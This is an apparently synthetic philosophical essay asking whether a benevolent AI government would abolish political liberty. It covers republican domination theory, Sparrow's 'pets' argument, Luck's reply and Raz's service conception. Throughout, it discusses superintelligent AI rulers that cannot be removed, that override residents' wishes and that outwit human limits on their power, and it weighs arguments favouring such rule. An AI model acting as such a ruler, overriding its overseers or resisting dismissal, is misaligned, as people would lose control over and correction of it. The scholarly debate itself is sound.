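# Whether a benevolent AI-run government would eliminate political liberty

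## What the question means: AI rule, benevolence and three kinds of liberty

Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people can be free under a wise and kind ruler they did not choose. Such a ruler was mostly hypothetical, because real kings tended not to be wise or kind enough. An artificial intelligence far more capable than any human might be both, which gives the argument a new form. If benevolent AI systems governed well, would the people under them still have political liberty, meaning a real share in choosing, directing and removing their rulers and in making the laws?

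In a hypothetical city of half a million people, an AI system sets the budget, decides court cases and directs the police. It does all of this well. Trials that used to take two years take two weeks, the clinics have enough nurses, and the police hardly ever arrest the wrong person. Residents speak, worship, trade and change jobs as they please, and they can move away. They can also petition the AI, which reads every petition and replies with reasons. The AI closes a tram line to pay for a new clinic, though most residents would rather keep the tram. It explains, courteously and correctly, that the clinic will do them more good. Residents have no council to appeal to and no elections, and the city's charter doesn't allow anyone to dismiss the AI. The question is what liberty, if any, they have lost.

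Some people think a benevolent AI government would take away no liberty that matters, while others think it would take away nearly all of it. They often mean different things by liberty, and they may also have different forms of AI rule in mind.

### Four grades of AI rule

AI-run government comes in four grades, which differ in how much they take out of human hands.

| Grade | What the AI does | What the citizens keep |
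|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Recommends laws, budgets and verdicts | Human officials decide, and citizens elect and dismiss those officials |
| Administrator | Applies human-made laws and budgets, with binding decisions in particular cases | Lawmaking, and the power to change the AI's instructions or replace it |
| Removable ruler | Makes law and policy as well as applying them | The power to dismiss the AI, by a vote or a similar procedure |
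| Irremovable ruler | Makes law and policy as well as applying them | At most a right to petition |

The AI in the example is an irremovable ruler. If residents could vote every four years on whether to keep it, it would be a removable ruler, even if it still closed the tram line and opened the clinic. The grades depend on who actually holds power, whatever the charter says. If a council adopts every recommendation because its members can no longer follow the reasoning, the AI is an adviser in name only, which is why the list includes advisers. A recall vote gives residents little power if the AI's police could ignore the result.

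The AI in question is a superintelligence, which *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009) defines as a general intelligence that vastly outperforms the best human brains in every significant cognitive domain, including social intuition and wisdom. To set up a scenario, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) assumes that superintelligence will arrive this century, but does not argue that this is likely. The question about liberty can also assume its arrival, without a date, because it asks what would follow if such a system governed.

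AI rule is less risky to try in a city, because residents can leave and a national parliament could presumably step in. Neither remedy need exist under a singleton, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. Bostrom points out that rivals can overtake a badly run state today or intervene in it, some of its people emigrate, and better-run neighbours give reformers a model. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and it might last for ever.

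But a singleton could be a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that kept to a few background tasks, such as guaranteeing security, and that most people never noticed. We therefore cannot tell from the term alone which of the four grades applies. Bostrom's example of a friendly superintelligent machine comes closest to the irremovable ruler. He stipulates that no other entity could threaten it or thwart its plans, so its subjects could dismiss it only if it let them.

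### What benevolence includes and what it leaves out

A benevolent ruler aims at the good of the people it governs and judges that good accurately. A system could do either without the other. It might want the best for the city but badly misjudge what losing the tram does to the old people who live along the line, or it might predict every effect and not care. Bostrom (2009) leaves open whether superintelligence would turn out well, and argues that a good outcome depends in particular on the goals its designers build in. He is more hopeful about judgement. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) holds that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit. That condition matters because greater intelligence would not resolve any moral disagreements that survive full information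 and clear thought on all sides.

Answerability is a relation in which a ruler owes people an account of what it does and they can act if the account doesn't satisfy them. Good intentions and accurate judgement don't create that relation. The city's AI constantly gives accounts, but the residents can't act on them. The subjects of a shrewd and kindly hereditary monarch are in the same position. A lazy mayor who faces an election is answerable even if he isn't benevolent, because the voters can remove him.

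People have reasons to want even a good ruler to be answerable to them. In *The Liberty of Ancients Compared with that of Moderns*, an 1819 lecture, the Swiss-French politician Benjamin Constant likened elected representatives to the stewards whom rich men hire to run their estates. He said that owners, unless they are idiots, watch closely in case their stewards prove negligent, corruptible or incapable, and that a people must likewise keep the right to discard its representatives. A steward with good intentions and accurate judgement would have none of these faults, but the owner would still have to confirm this and keep checking that it remained true. An owner who can no longer dismiss his steward has also lost control of the estate, even if it is run well.

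A benevolent AI might conclude that self-government is part of the residents' good and set up elections for that reason. Its benevolence would then have made it answerable to them, but only by transferring power to them. If the AI gives up the means of overriding the results, it becomes a ruler the residents can remove, or something less, but otherwise they vote only with its permission.

### Three kinds of liberty

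Constant's lecture is also the usual starting point for distinguishing kinds of liberty. He had lived through the French Revolution and thought its leaders had done great harm by confusing ancient liberty with modern liberty. For the ancients, liberty meant a direct share in collective power. The citizen voted on laws in the public square, decided on war and peace, and called magistrates to account, but he had almost no private independence. Public authority regulated his work and above all his religion, and at Sparta a musician could not add a string to his lyre without offending the magistrates. For moderns, liberty means living under laws and not under anyone's arbitrary will, choosing an occupation, holding and expressing opinions, using their property, and coming and going without permission.

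The residents of the AI-run city have nearly all of this modern liberty and none of the ancient kind. Constant's list of modern liberties ends with some influence over the government, through elections or through petitions that the authorities are more or less compelled to heed. The residents lack this influence because nothing compels the AI to heed them.

Constant thought that private liberty mattered more than political liberty to people in large commercial states, where a single voter can hardly perceive any effect of his own vote. A defender of the city can therefore argue that a resident who has lost one vote among several hundred thousand has lost very little influence. But Constant argued that political liberty guarantees individual liberty, and that giving it up because private life is pleasant would be like living on the first floor and not caring whether the house stands on sand.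 He foresaw that a benevolent ruler would offer to take charge of everyone's happiness and spare them the trouble, and he wanted people to refuse the offer and the authorities to confine themselves to being just. He also thought that taking part in public affairs enlarges people's minds. The more reliable an AI ruler is, the less people need the guarantee, provided they can tell how reliable it is, but they lose the mental exercise just as much under a perfect ruler as under a bad one.

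The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin drew a related but sharper distinction in *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1969), a lecture he first gave in 1958. "Negative" liberty is the area within which a person can act without interference from others. "Positive" liberty concerns the source of control and grows out of the wish to be one's own master. (Berlin sometimes calls negative liberty "political liberty", but this report calls it personal liberty.) Berlin observes that negative liberty can coexist with autocracy, since a democracy may take many liberties away from its citizens and a "liberal-minded despot" may leave his subjects a large measure of personal freedom. He therefore treats "Who governs me?" and "How far does government interfere with me?" as logically distinct questions.

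The residents have lost no personal liberty by this measure, and they may have gained some. They have more of it now if the elected mayor's police used to arrest innocent people every week and the AI's police hardly ever do.

The economist Friedrich Hayek draws the same distinction from a libertarian position in *The Constitution of Liberty*. He defines freedom as the state of a person whom no one else can coerce by arbitrary will, and political freedom as people's participation in choosing their government, in legislation and in the control of administration. A person can have either without the other. Hayek had seen millions of people vote themselves into complete dependence on a tyrant. Conversely, in his view, resident aliens in the United States, people too young to vote and the inhabitants of the District of Columbia (who had no vote in national elections when he wrote) had full personal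 liberty but no political liberty. He also cites the decrees by which ancient Greek cities freed slaves, which normally granted legal status as a protected member of the community, immunity from arbitrary arrest, the right to work at whatever one wished and the right to move about, but not the vote.

So a libertarian who follows Hayek is mainly defending personal liberty, and will first worry about whether the city's AI sets general rules or directs particular people's lives. According to the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Hayek's The Constitution of Liberty* (2016), Hayek still regarded democracy as the best practicable form of government, so long as a majority stays committed to individual liberty, the rule of law and limited government.

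The resident alien and the teenager in his examples also live among voters who can vote out their government, and their own security may owe something to that. So the examples show that one person can be free without a vote, but not that everybody in a city could be, all at once and permanently.

Philosophers in the republican tradition argue that Berlin's two kinds of liberty leave out a third, freedom from domination. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, a study of advertising and social media algorithms, gives the example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him but could do so at any moment. The slave has negative liberty, at least for now, but republicans consider him unfree because he is dominated. By roughly the test that the philosopher Philip Pettit proposed, this means that another party holds power over him that it can use as it likes and need not answer for.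 The slave will probably adjust his conduct to what he thinks the master wants, so the master controls him without interfering.

On this view, the residents' problem began long before the tram closed. The AI could have any of them arrested tomorrow, and only its own good character prevents it. Hayek is closer to this view than his remarks about voting suggest. He describes freedom with the old phrase "independence of the arbitrary will of another", and he insists that a slave who lives in luxury still depends on his master. For Hayek, a free man is subject only to the same laws as his fellow citizens. Whether the residents meet that standard depends on whether anything holds the AI to its own laws, and in the example nothing does except the AI's intentions.

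These definitions are awkward to apply to a machine. Berlin speaks of interference by other human beings, and Hayek of coercion by men. In Hayek's example, a climber who falls into a crevasse is stuck but not unfree in the relevant sense, and it is unclear whether an AI ruler is more like a human master or the crevasse. Hamilton reports an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that algorithms have no wills and so cannot count as dominating agents, and that government by algorithm could therefore reduce domination under the right conditions. That may hold for a program that mechanically works out a tax bill, but it is much harder to believe of a system that chooses between a tram line and a clinic, answers objections and sends out the police. Berlin and Hayek wanted to separate deliberate obstruction from bad luck, and when a ruler that pursues aims obstructs people, it does so deliberately,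 even if it is a machine.

### What follows by definition and what needs evidence

If political liberty means a share in ruling, part of the question can be answered by definition. People who cannot choose or remove the AI that governs them, or make laws, have no share in ruling, however benevolent the AI is. This is true but trivial, because it applies equally to a hereditary king or an occupying army and doesn't depend on any facts about AI.

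Berlin spent much of his lecture attacking the idea that people rule themselves when their government does what they would choose if they were wiser and better informed. Someone might use that idea to argue that the residents rule through the AI. Berlin allowed that another person may know what is good for me when I do not, and may even be right on occasion to force it on me. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to say that I have therefore chosen it, through some truer self that I know nothing about. People can easily confuse this idea with self-government. Berlin described the self-governing sense of freedom in a 1962 television interview, reproduced in the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty*. Within a few sentences he moved from the wish to govern oneself to the attitude of people who accept any amount of control from rulers who sympathize with them or understand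 their interests. A benevolent AI would understand the residents' interests extremely well, but they voted for the clinic only in the sense that Berlin rejected.

The other grades of AI rule are harder to classify under this definition. An AI administrator under an elected parliament leaves lawmaking with the parliament, at least on paper. A removable AI ruler is a mixed case, because citizens who can dismiss it every four years but never write a law have only part of what political liberty requires. How much the power to dismiss is worth depends on the factual question of whether citizens can judge the AI's performance and enforce their decision.

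The claim that benevolent AI rule must abolish political liberty is much stronger than the claim that it probably would. One coherent counterexample would refute the first claim, and an AI administrator that a parliament really controls appears to be one. The second claim could still be true, because such an arrangement might be possible but tend to decay into something else. Berlin drew a similar distinction when he denied any necessary connection between individual liberty and democratic rule, but granted that self-government may, on the whole, protect civil liberties better than other regimes do. A liberal despot is conceivable, even if few despots are liberal or stay liberal for long.

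Even when political liberty is certainly lost, people can disagree about how much the loss matters. Berlin and Hayek both deny that gains elsewhere cancel it. Berlin accepts that people may rightly give up some freedom for justice or to relieve misery, but insists that what they give up is still freedom. Hayek denies that personal and political liberty share a common element that could be added up, and leaves people to decide which they value more. A resident can therefore say, without confusion, that the clinics and the honest police are worth more to her than a vote, but she would be mistaken to call the exchange an increase in political liberty.

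How good a trade she has made depends partly on how much of politics is a matter of expertise. Berlin opened his lecture by remarking that where people agree about ends, the only questions left are about means, and "experts or machines" can settle those. If everyone in the city puts health before convenience, the choice between the tram and the clinic is a question of means, and the AI is clearly the right one to decide it. But the residents who wanted the tram may have understood the health figures and cared more about something else.

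## The case that even a kind AI ruler makes its subjects unfree

Republican philosophers think a resident who gives up her vote in exchange for good clinics gives up her other freedoms too, because she can then speak, worship and change jobs only with the AI's permission. If they are right, someone who would rather have good clinics than a vote is wrong to assume that she would keep her independence in private life.

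### Pettit's test of domination

Pettit's full test, in *Republicanism* (1997), is that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, with choices the other could otherwise make. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he describes interference broadly enough to include removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these.

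*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) quotes Pettit's 1997 book, which calls an act arbitrary if it depends only on the agent's own decision, so that nothing forces the agent to follow the interests of the people affected, as those people judge them. The city's AI does follow the residents' interests, but nothing forces it to, and it relies on its own judgement of what those interests are. Pettit now warns readers not to confuse an arbitrary power to interfere, meaning an unchecked one, with a power to interfere in arbitrary ways. The AI never decides anything on a whim, but its power is still arbitrary because it is unchecked, even if the AI always uses it sensibly.

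Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, notes that Pettit later replaced "arbitrary" with "uncontrolled", and retells an example to show what control means. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only at 24 hours' notice. If he asks for the key at once and the friend refuses, the friend interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because the man set the terms himself. The friend would dominate him by keeping the key out of goodwill without such an agreement. The AI that closes a tram line for the residents' health is like the friend with no agreement, so on this view it dominates them.

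Pettit is mainly concerned with what he calls the basic liberties, such as managing one's own affairs, communicating, moving house and making contracts. In his example, an employer could fire an employee for speaking out about politics but allows it at election time. The employee can then speak as he likes, but the employer ultimately controls whether he may. Pettit asks for enough protection against this sort of power that people can look one another in the eye without having good reason to be afraid or deferential because of the other's power to interfere. Republicans call this standard the eyeball test, and it doesn't require perfect protection.

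### How the four grades of AI rule fare

An AI that only advises, leaving decisions to humans, can still interfere with their choices, because misrepresenting an option is a form of interference. If the councillors can't check the AI's forecasts, and it could slant them at will, it has power over what they believe their options are.

Hamilton makes a similar complaint about the algorithms that already choose people's news and advertisements. Companies can shape what users think by promoting or burying content, and users can't hold them to account. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted advertisements won't spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of what the algorithm might do, and he can't control it. Hamilton concedes that recent research dispels some fears about social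 media's harmful effects, but he thinks the power is objectionable whether or not anyone uses it. His test is sensitive enough to count a problem that the shopper escapes with a couple of clicks, and an adviser whose forecasts fed into every law would be much harder to avoid.

An administrator interferes with people all day long. It fines them, refuses permits and decides cases. Whether it dominates them depends on who makes the rules it applies and whether anyone can challenge its decisions. Besides denying that algorithms have wills, Sparks and Jayaram argue, in Hamilton's account, that automation removes officials' discretion, along with judgements that vary with an official's mood, hunger or pride. They attach conditions. The people's representatives must put the system in place, and citizens must be able to appeal, either to a human authority or to another automated system. A parliament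 could meet these conditions with an AI administrator, and its citizens might then be freer than they were under human clerks. (An appeal to a second AI would achieve little if the first one controlled it.)

An AI ruler that citizens can remove is harder to classify. *Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) describes two levels of control that citizens have over a government. They campaign, vote and go to court, and they stand ready to resist if the government stops obeying the democratic rules. A vote every four years on whether to keep the AI gives them only part of this control. If the AI decides to knock down a resident's house in the second year, she can't take it to court, and she has to wait two years to cast one vote among several hundred thousand. Since Pettit's test allows for degrees, it seems sensible to conclude that this ruler dominates her less than an irremovable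 one would.

A ruler that cannot be removed fails the test by definition, however well it behaves, because it can interfere in any choice the residents make and they have no way to restrain it.

### Sparrow's argument about pets

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the test to superintelligence in 2023. He begins with a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that computers, if they ever took control, might with luck keep us as pets. Many people who worry about superintelligence hope to make it "friendly", meaning that it would keep caring about human welfare. Sparrow argues that even if they succeeded, humans would be unfree.

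Sparrow argues that a friendly AI that interfered with us only for our own good would still be a benevolent dictator. Freedom has to be resilient, he argues, so that it doesn't vanish as soon as a stronger party changes its mind. A dog with a kind owner may have the run of the house, but only as long as the owner allows it. Power used in our interests is compatible with freedom only if we could resist it. Following Pettit, Sparrow holds that people must be able to contest decisions that don't answer to their interests or ideas, and that challenges may come from any part of society.

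An AI with a more limited role might ask people what they wanted, listen to their debates and then carry out their wishes. Sparrow thinks this idea has some merit but doesn't go far enough. He argues that power must be "hostage to reason", which means that a government has to justify itself in terms citizens accept, and that something has to check its power if they aren't convinced. The ultimate check is that citizens can overthrow it. The city's AI justifies itself admirably, but nothing happens to it when it fails to persuade them.

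Simpson argues that Pettit's conditions for popular control could be met without elections. Suppose a system could infer everyone's political preferences from their web searches and social media posts as accurately as an election does, and turn them into policy, giving each person equal weight. That would meet the conditions as long as people were also disposed to resist a government that ignored the results. Without that disposition, even an AI that read the residents' wishes perfectly would not meet Pettit's conditions.

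Sparrow says that writers on superintelligence treat it as "an article of faith" that a superintelligent AI could outwit any human attempt to limit its power. If so, only the AI's benevolence would protect people, and they would still be unfree because they would be subject to its will. Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, we should reconsider whether to do AI research at all.

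He borrows the premise about overthrow from the people he is criticising, so his conclusion is no more certain than that premise. (Whether citizens could in practice remove such a ruler is a separate question.) The premise is about what a superintelligence could do, whatever office it holds. If it is true, a superintelligent adviser with no formal authority dominates people about as much as an irremovable ruler, and the four grades hardly matter. But a city's residents would be just as unable to dismiss a mediocre AI if the city's charter forbade it and the police obeyed the AI.

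Sparrow also applies the eyeball test. An AI probably has no eyes to meet, and looking into its security cameras won't reassure people that it regards them as equals. He expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs and cats do to their owners, and to find it hard to make plans while they worry about how it will respond. This prediction fits a moody master better than a benevolent one. Residents would have no reason to flatter an AI if they understood that it aimed at their good and judged it accurately. Their lack of anxiety wouldn't show that they were free, though. Pettit points out that people can be dominated without knowing it, and may discover only years later that someone had them in his power.

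### An AI that could never want to do harm

Sparrow's argument is weakest against an AI that is certain never to turn on us, a guarantee some researchers would require before calling an AI friendly. Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits, but he answers that the machine could still "eat" us (his joking shorthand for the worst outcome) if it wanted to, so we would still be at its mercy. People would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to eat them.

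That is a large concession, because it allows that one kind of superintelligence would leave human freedom intact. Sparrow doubts that anyone could build it. He suspects that a system with hardwired desires might not be a genuine agent, and he thinks humans probably couldn't impose such limits on a superintelligence. He also fears that locking in its motives would lock in its mistakes about our interests. These are reasons for pessimism about particular designs, but they don't show that a friendly superintelligence must make people unfree.

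The doubt about agency is also weak. Luck (2024) observes in *Freedom, AI and God* that an ordinary decent person can't form a real desire to torture a child for fun, yet is still an agent. Pettit's theory even seems to allow that hardwiring could properly check an AI. According to Simpson, Pettit has accepted that a restraint inside the powerful party's own mind can count as a proper check if it is disabling, as a phobia is. A master who merely dislikes cruelty still has a master's power, but a phobia of whips would leave him unable to use one. An AI that can't form certain wishes seems more like the master with the phobia.

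However, which wishes the AI was unable to form would matter a great deal. It closed the tram line out of concern for the residents, so it would have closed it even if it had been unable to want to harm them. Luck quotes a later book in which Pettit describes imposing one's own reading of someone's interests, and discounting theirs as inferior, as paternalism and a clear case of domination. To pass the test, the machine would have to be unable to override the residents' verdict. It would then have to go when they told it to, so it would no longer be an irremovable ruler. And if an engineer could lift this limitation, the residents would depend on the engineer.

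### Luck's reply: freedom lost, but not for the worse

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, thinks Sparrow's reasoning proves too much. In Luck's restatement, we should want to be free, so we should want not to be dominated by anything, and because a friendly superintelligence would dominate us, we shouldn't want one to exist. He then replaces the superintelligence with God, meaning only a being at least as powerful, knowing and good as the AI, and perhaps one that never intervenes in the world.

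Each of Sparrow's points also applies to God. God's goodness doesn't give humans any control over God, and they can't overthrow God or look God in the eye as equals. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that no good God exists. Luck directs this argument at people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one, and expects them to reject one of the premises. A republican without that wish could accept the conclusion.

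Luck's other argument, which doesn't rely on theology, compares two futures in which humanity has a friendly superintelligence and uses it to develop technologies that slowly corrupt human desires. To protect their luxuries, people decide to attack every alien civilization that has or might soon have a superintelligence. In the first future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or subjugates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI can act against human interests when appropriate, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is obviously better, even though the AI dominates humanity in that future and not in the first.

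Luck concludes that we should want optimal rather than maximal freedom. A person has optimal freedom if she is as free as she can be while something exists that could override her, and would do so only for the right reasons. Luck draws an everyday parallel from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some unchecked power over their children because removing it would deprive the children of adequate care and intimacy. He uses the parallel only to show that domination is sometimes acceptable, not to claim that adults are like children.

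Luck and Sparrow agree that life under a friendly superintelligence involves domination and that domination reduces freedom. Luck denies that this loss is bad when the right kind of agent is responsible for it, but he isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be that kind of agent. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, but he insists that we should see the prospect as a threat. Luck's reply therefore offers a reason to accept the loss of political liberty but doesn't support the claim that liberty would survive.

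The two futures in Luck's story make a persuasive case for stopping a massacre, but republicans already accept that someone should stop people from killing others, as long as the people control whoever does it. Luck's story adds a case in which the people are the killers, so an enforcer under their control would be useless. That supports an AI with a reserve power to prevent atrocities, but gives much less support to an AI that also runs everyday services such as trams. Luck says it would be wrong to step in when a parent scolds a child a little too harshly, but right when a parent burns a child with a cigarette. But if the AI alone decides which cases call for interference, it also has power over the scolding parent, and on Pettit's test it dominates that parent simply by having that power.

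Luck also thinks that Pettit may be more sympathetic to machine rulers than Sparrow is. In his 1997 book, Pettit worried that his plans for a republic might be an unattainable wish-list, and wondered whether only "god-like creatures, machine-like creatures, or whatever" could sustain it. Luck grants that this may be just a rhetorical device. Pettit's republic was full of checks on power, and he worried about whether human beings were reliable enough to operate them. An incorruptible machine might make an excellent judge or auditor in such a republic, but Pettit doesn't suggest in that passage that the machine could do without the checks.

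### Does an unused power take away freedom?

Other philosophers reject the idea shared by Luck and Sparrow. According to Simpson, critics including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer argue that the probability of interference over time can explain whatever is valuable in republican freedom. Kramer imagines a gentle giant who could overpower all his neighbours but lives alone. He accepts that the giant dominates them but denies that this makes them any less free.

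Unlike a recluse, the city's AI collects taxes and closes tram lines. On the probability view, the residents lose some freedom through these acts, as people do under any government. They lose hardly any more through the arrests that the AI could make but almost certainly won't.

A simple formula shows where the two sides disagree:

probability of interference = probability that the ruler wants to interfere × probability that it succeeds if it wants to

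Suppose there is one chance in ten that an elected mayor will want to lock up a critic, but the courts and the press would stop him 99 times out of 100. The critic's risk is one in a thousand. Suppose the chance that the AI will ever want to lock her up is one in a million, but nothing would stop it if it did. Her risk is then one in a million, and on the probability view she is far safer, and freer, under the AI. A republican looks at the second factor, which is one in a hundred under the mayor and a certainty under the AI, and thinks that she is freer under the mayor. (The figures are invented, but any sufficiently benevolent ruler would produce the same pattern.)

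Republicans do take probability into account. Lovett and Pettit want protection to be as likely as possible to work in each situation that might arise, however unlikely the situation is, but they don't count a ruler's good intentions as protection. Pettit's reason, which Simpson quotes, is that people can't make themselves free by "cozying up to the powerful". A slave who charms his master every morning may lower his risk of a beating almost to nothing, but it would be absurd to call him free for that reason.

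This argument works well against human masters but less well against a benevolent AI, which no one needs to charm. Republicans are then left with only the claim that it is bad to depend on another's will. Simpson suspects that the debate has reached a standoff over words, pointing out that "She will not interfere, but she could" sounds like unfreedom, while "She could interfere, but she will not" sounds like freedom, though both sentences report the same facts.

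Some republicans give probability a larger role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, considers members of racial and sexual minorities who fear rogue police officers or harassers, and argues that in specific circumstances their freedom can depend on what they have good reason to believe about the risk. On an account like this, the AI would have to be trustworthy and the residents would need good reason to believe that it was, which is harder to get when the AI is much cleverer than they are.

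Niko Kolodny, a philosopher broadly sympathetic to republicanism, gives a different account of what is wrong with having a kind master. He thinks the main problem is that the slave has to live as another person's inferior. As Pettit explains Kolodny's view, this kind of inferiority can hold only between individual, natural persons, because it makes no sense to rank a person below a collective body. An AI isn't a natural person either, so the residents presumably wouldn't be its inferiors in Kolodny's sense, although they might be inferior to any humans who directed it. Kolodny accepts that people may also object to being subject to an "alien power", but he thinks this complaint has less force. Someone who agrees with him should therefore find an AI ruler less objectionable than an equally powerful and kind human one.

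### Would every society fail the test?

Simpson argues that domination is inescapable, which would make it a poor guide to whether people are free. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters, none of whom is strong enough to interfere with him on his own, though any two together could. By Pettit's reasoning the slave is unfree, since he does what he wants only because no two masters have decided to stop him. But everyone is in this position, since the customers in a café could gang up on a stranger and villagers could turn on a neighbour.

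Pettit can't dismiss these powers as imaginary, because his own theory relies on one of them, the power of citizens to rise up together, to keep the state from dominating them. Simpson argues that if citizens have that power, they can also overpower any one citizen, and if they lack it, the state dominates them all, so nobody is free in either case. Kolodny argues separately that an equal but tiny share in a collective decision doesn't give any individual control over it, so even a democratic state dominates its citizens.

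Lovett and Pettit reply that people who might act together aren't necessarily able to do so yet. Suppose two neighbours would each like to attack a woman who jogs through the park, but neither could manage it alone. They can't do it together until each knows what the other wants and they share some idea of where and when to meet, so before then they are only a potential threat. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the rest would back him up. They could act together at any moment, so they dominated the black customer even if they let him stay. Lovett and Pettit think that the habits and civic groups that enable citizens of a healthy democracy to act together against an abusive government also make it difficult to organize a mob against one person.

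This reply is fairly convincing about ordinary societies, if they are healthy, but it doesn't apply to an AI ruler. A government run by one AI doesn't have to find allies, learn their wishes or agree on a meeting place. It already has the police and a plan for using them, and lacks only the desire to do so. A superintelligent adviser with no control over police or budgets is closer to the two neighbours in the park. It would first have to acquire the means to interfere with people, so we can't yet conclude, as Sparrow's argument implies, that its mere existence dominates everyone. But Lovett and Pettit admit that people can reasonably fear those who could easily acquire such an ability, and a superintelligence might acquire it very easily.

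The philosopher Lars Moen is less sure that republicans have escaped the objection. In *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off* (2023), he finds that republican freedom might be possible but that its standard of protection is too vague to settle the question. The eyeball test is vague because it leaves people to decide how much protection is enough. That makes borderline cases such as the removable ruler hard to judge, but a ruler that nothing can check fails the test on any reading.

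Simpson thinks that freedom must be compatible with relying on other people's restraint, and that people with enough self-control therefore don't threaten anyone's freedom. He draws from this an old republican lesson, that a free society needs virtuous citizens and leaders as well as good institutions. He doesn't apply this to machines. But if he is right that a neighbour's reliable decency is enough to leave someone free, it is hard to see why an AI's reliable decency wouldn't be enough too. Republicans who objected to the city's ruler would then have to argue about how reliable the ruler was.

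## The case that citizens must share in making the law

Many democrats would object to the city's ruler even if it were perfectly reliable, because they think that being ruled well is different from ruling oneself. Suppose the AI sets the local income tax at 9 per cent to pay for a flood wall, without asking anyone. Twenty years later every resident agrees, by their own standards, that no other rate would have been better. A shopkeeper who wanted low taxes finds that a lower rate would have cost him more in flood damage, and a nurse who wanted generous public spending finds that a higher rate would have driven away the firms that pay for it. Real taxes hardly ever turn out this well, but the example rules out complaints about results. If the residents still have a complaint, it is that they had no part in making the law.

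### Kant's objection to fatherly rulers

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant describes a government that is benevolent towards its people as a father is towards his children. Its subjects must rely on the ruler's judgement about how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism" and thinks that people capable of having rights need a different kind of government, even if the ruler is benevolent.

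Kant argues that people disagree about what happiness is, so it can't be the basis of a law for everyone. He thinks laws should restrict each person's freedom only as far as everyone else's freedom requires, and leave people to look for happiness in their own way. When the AI closed the tram line because a clinic would do the residents more good, it was acting as a father in Kant's sense. The flood tax is a less clear case, because the AI turned out to be serving each resident's own idea of a good life.

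Kant also holds that a citizen is a co-legislator, so the residents can object to the tax as well. A law that binds everyone has to come from the will of the whole people, because a person can wrong others by deciding for them but can't wrong herself by deciding for herself. So no individual will can make law for a commonwealth, and the AI's will is not the people's will, however accurate the AI is.

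However, Kant treats the social contract as an idea that legislators should apply, which doesn't require the people's actual agreement. A law is just if a whole people could possibly agree to it, even if they would probably refuse if asked. In his example, subjects who think a war unnecessary can't call a war tax unjust if it falls proportionately on everyone, because the war might be unavoidable. They could protest if the tax exempted some landowners and not others of the same class. The flood tax passes this test easily, and a conscientious AI could apply the test without consulting anyone.

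Kant also excluded many people from voting, including women, servants and shop assistants. He gave the vote to wig-makers but not to barbers, though he admitted that the line was hard to draw. He expected representative government to arrive under an enlightened absolute monarch, who would protect the press and encourage his people to think for themselves. He might therefore have tolerated a ruling AI that was preparing to hand over power.

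According to the Kant Lexicon's *Despotism*, Kant elsewhere defines despotism as a state in which the same person holds legislative and executive authority. The city's AI makes the laws and carries them out, so it would be a despot by that definition even if it took no interest in anyone's happiness. An AI that only carried out laws made by an elected parliament would not fit the definition.

### The case for obeying whoever knows best

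The legal philosopher Joseph Raz thought that people could reasonably let someone else's judgement replace their own. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, illustrates his view with a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member wants the marina to run well, and the board is better placed to judge what that takes. She will probably do better by following the board's rules than by deciding for herself about each toy.

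Raz calls this the service conception of authority. Under its main condition, the "normal justification thesis", an authority is legitimate only if people conform better to reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to act on those reasons directly. The directive then replaces the reasons behind it. The member isn't supposed to weigh the ban against her own opinion of slides, because the board has already considered the arguments on both sides.

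A benevolent superintelligence meets this condition almost by definition. The residents already had reasons to keep their homes dry and their clinics open, and they acted on those reasons better by paying the AI's tax than they would have by setting their own. Raz defends democracy itself because it tends to produce sound decisions, so his defence is weak if an AI government would produce sounder ones.

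The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *Against Democracy* (2016) that many voters are too ignorant or biased to be entitled to power over others. He compares them to a jury that ignores the evidence, whose verdict a defendant shouldn't have to accept. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) points out that a superintelligent ruler would take this argument to its logical extreme. But Brennan's principle disqualifies incompetent rulers without requiring that the most competent candidate rule. A competent city council doesn't become incompetent because an AI could set taxes far better.

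Richard Arneson's view gives the AI a stronger claim to rule. He holds that only good results can justify democracy, and that nobody has a basic right to a vote, because a vote is a share of power over other people. On his view, if an AI would govern better over the long run than any feasible democracy, it should govern, and the tax it set was not flawed because citizens had no share in making it. Someone who agrees with Arneson still has to weigh the risk that the AI will go wrong in a way nobody can correct.

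Rost considers the appeal to results the strongest defence of AI government, but points out that it requires an independent way to tell whether the results are good. If the AI understands far better than anyone else how well the city's statistics capture what people care about, the residents may have to let it judge its own results.

### When deciding for oneself matters more than deciding well

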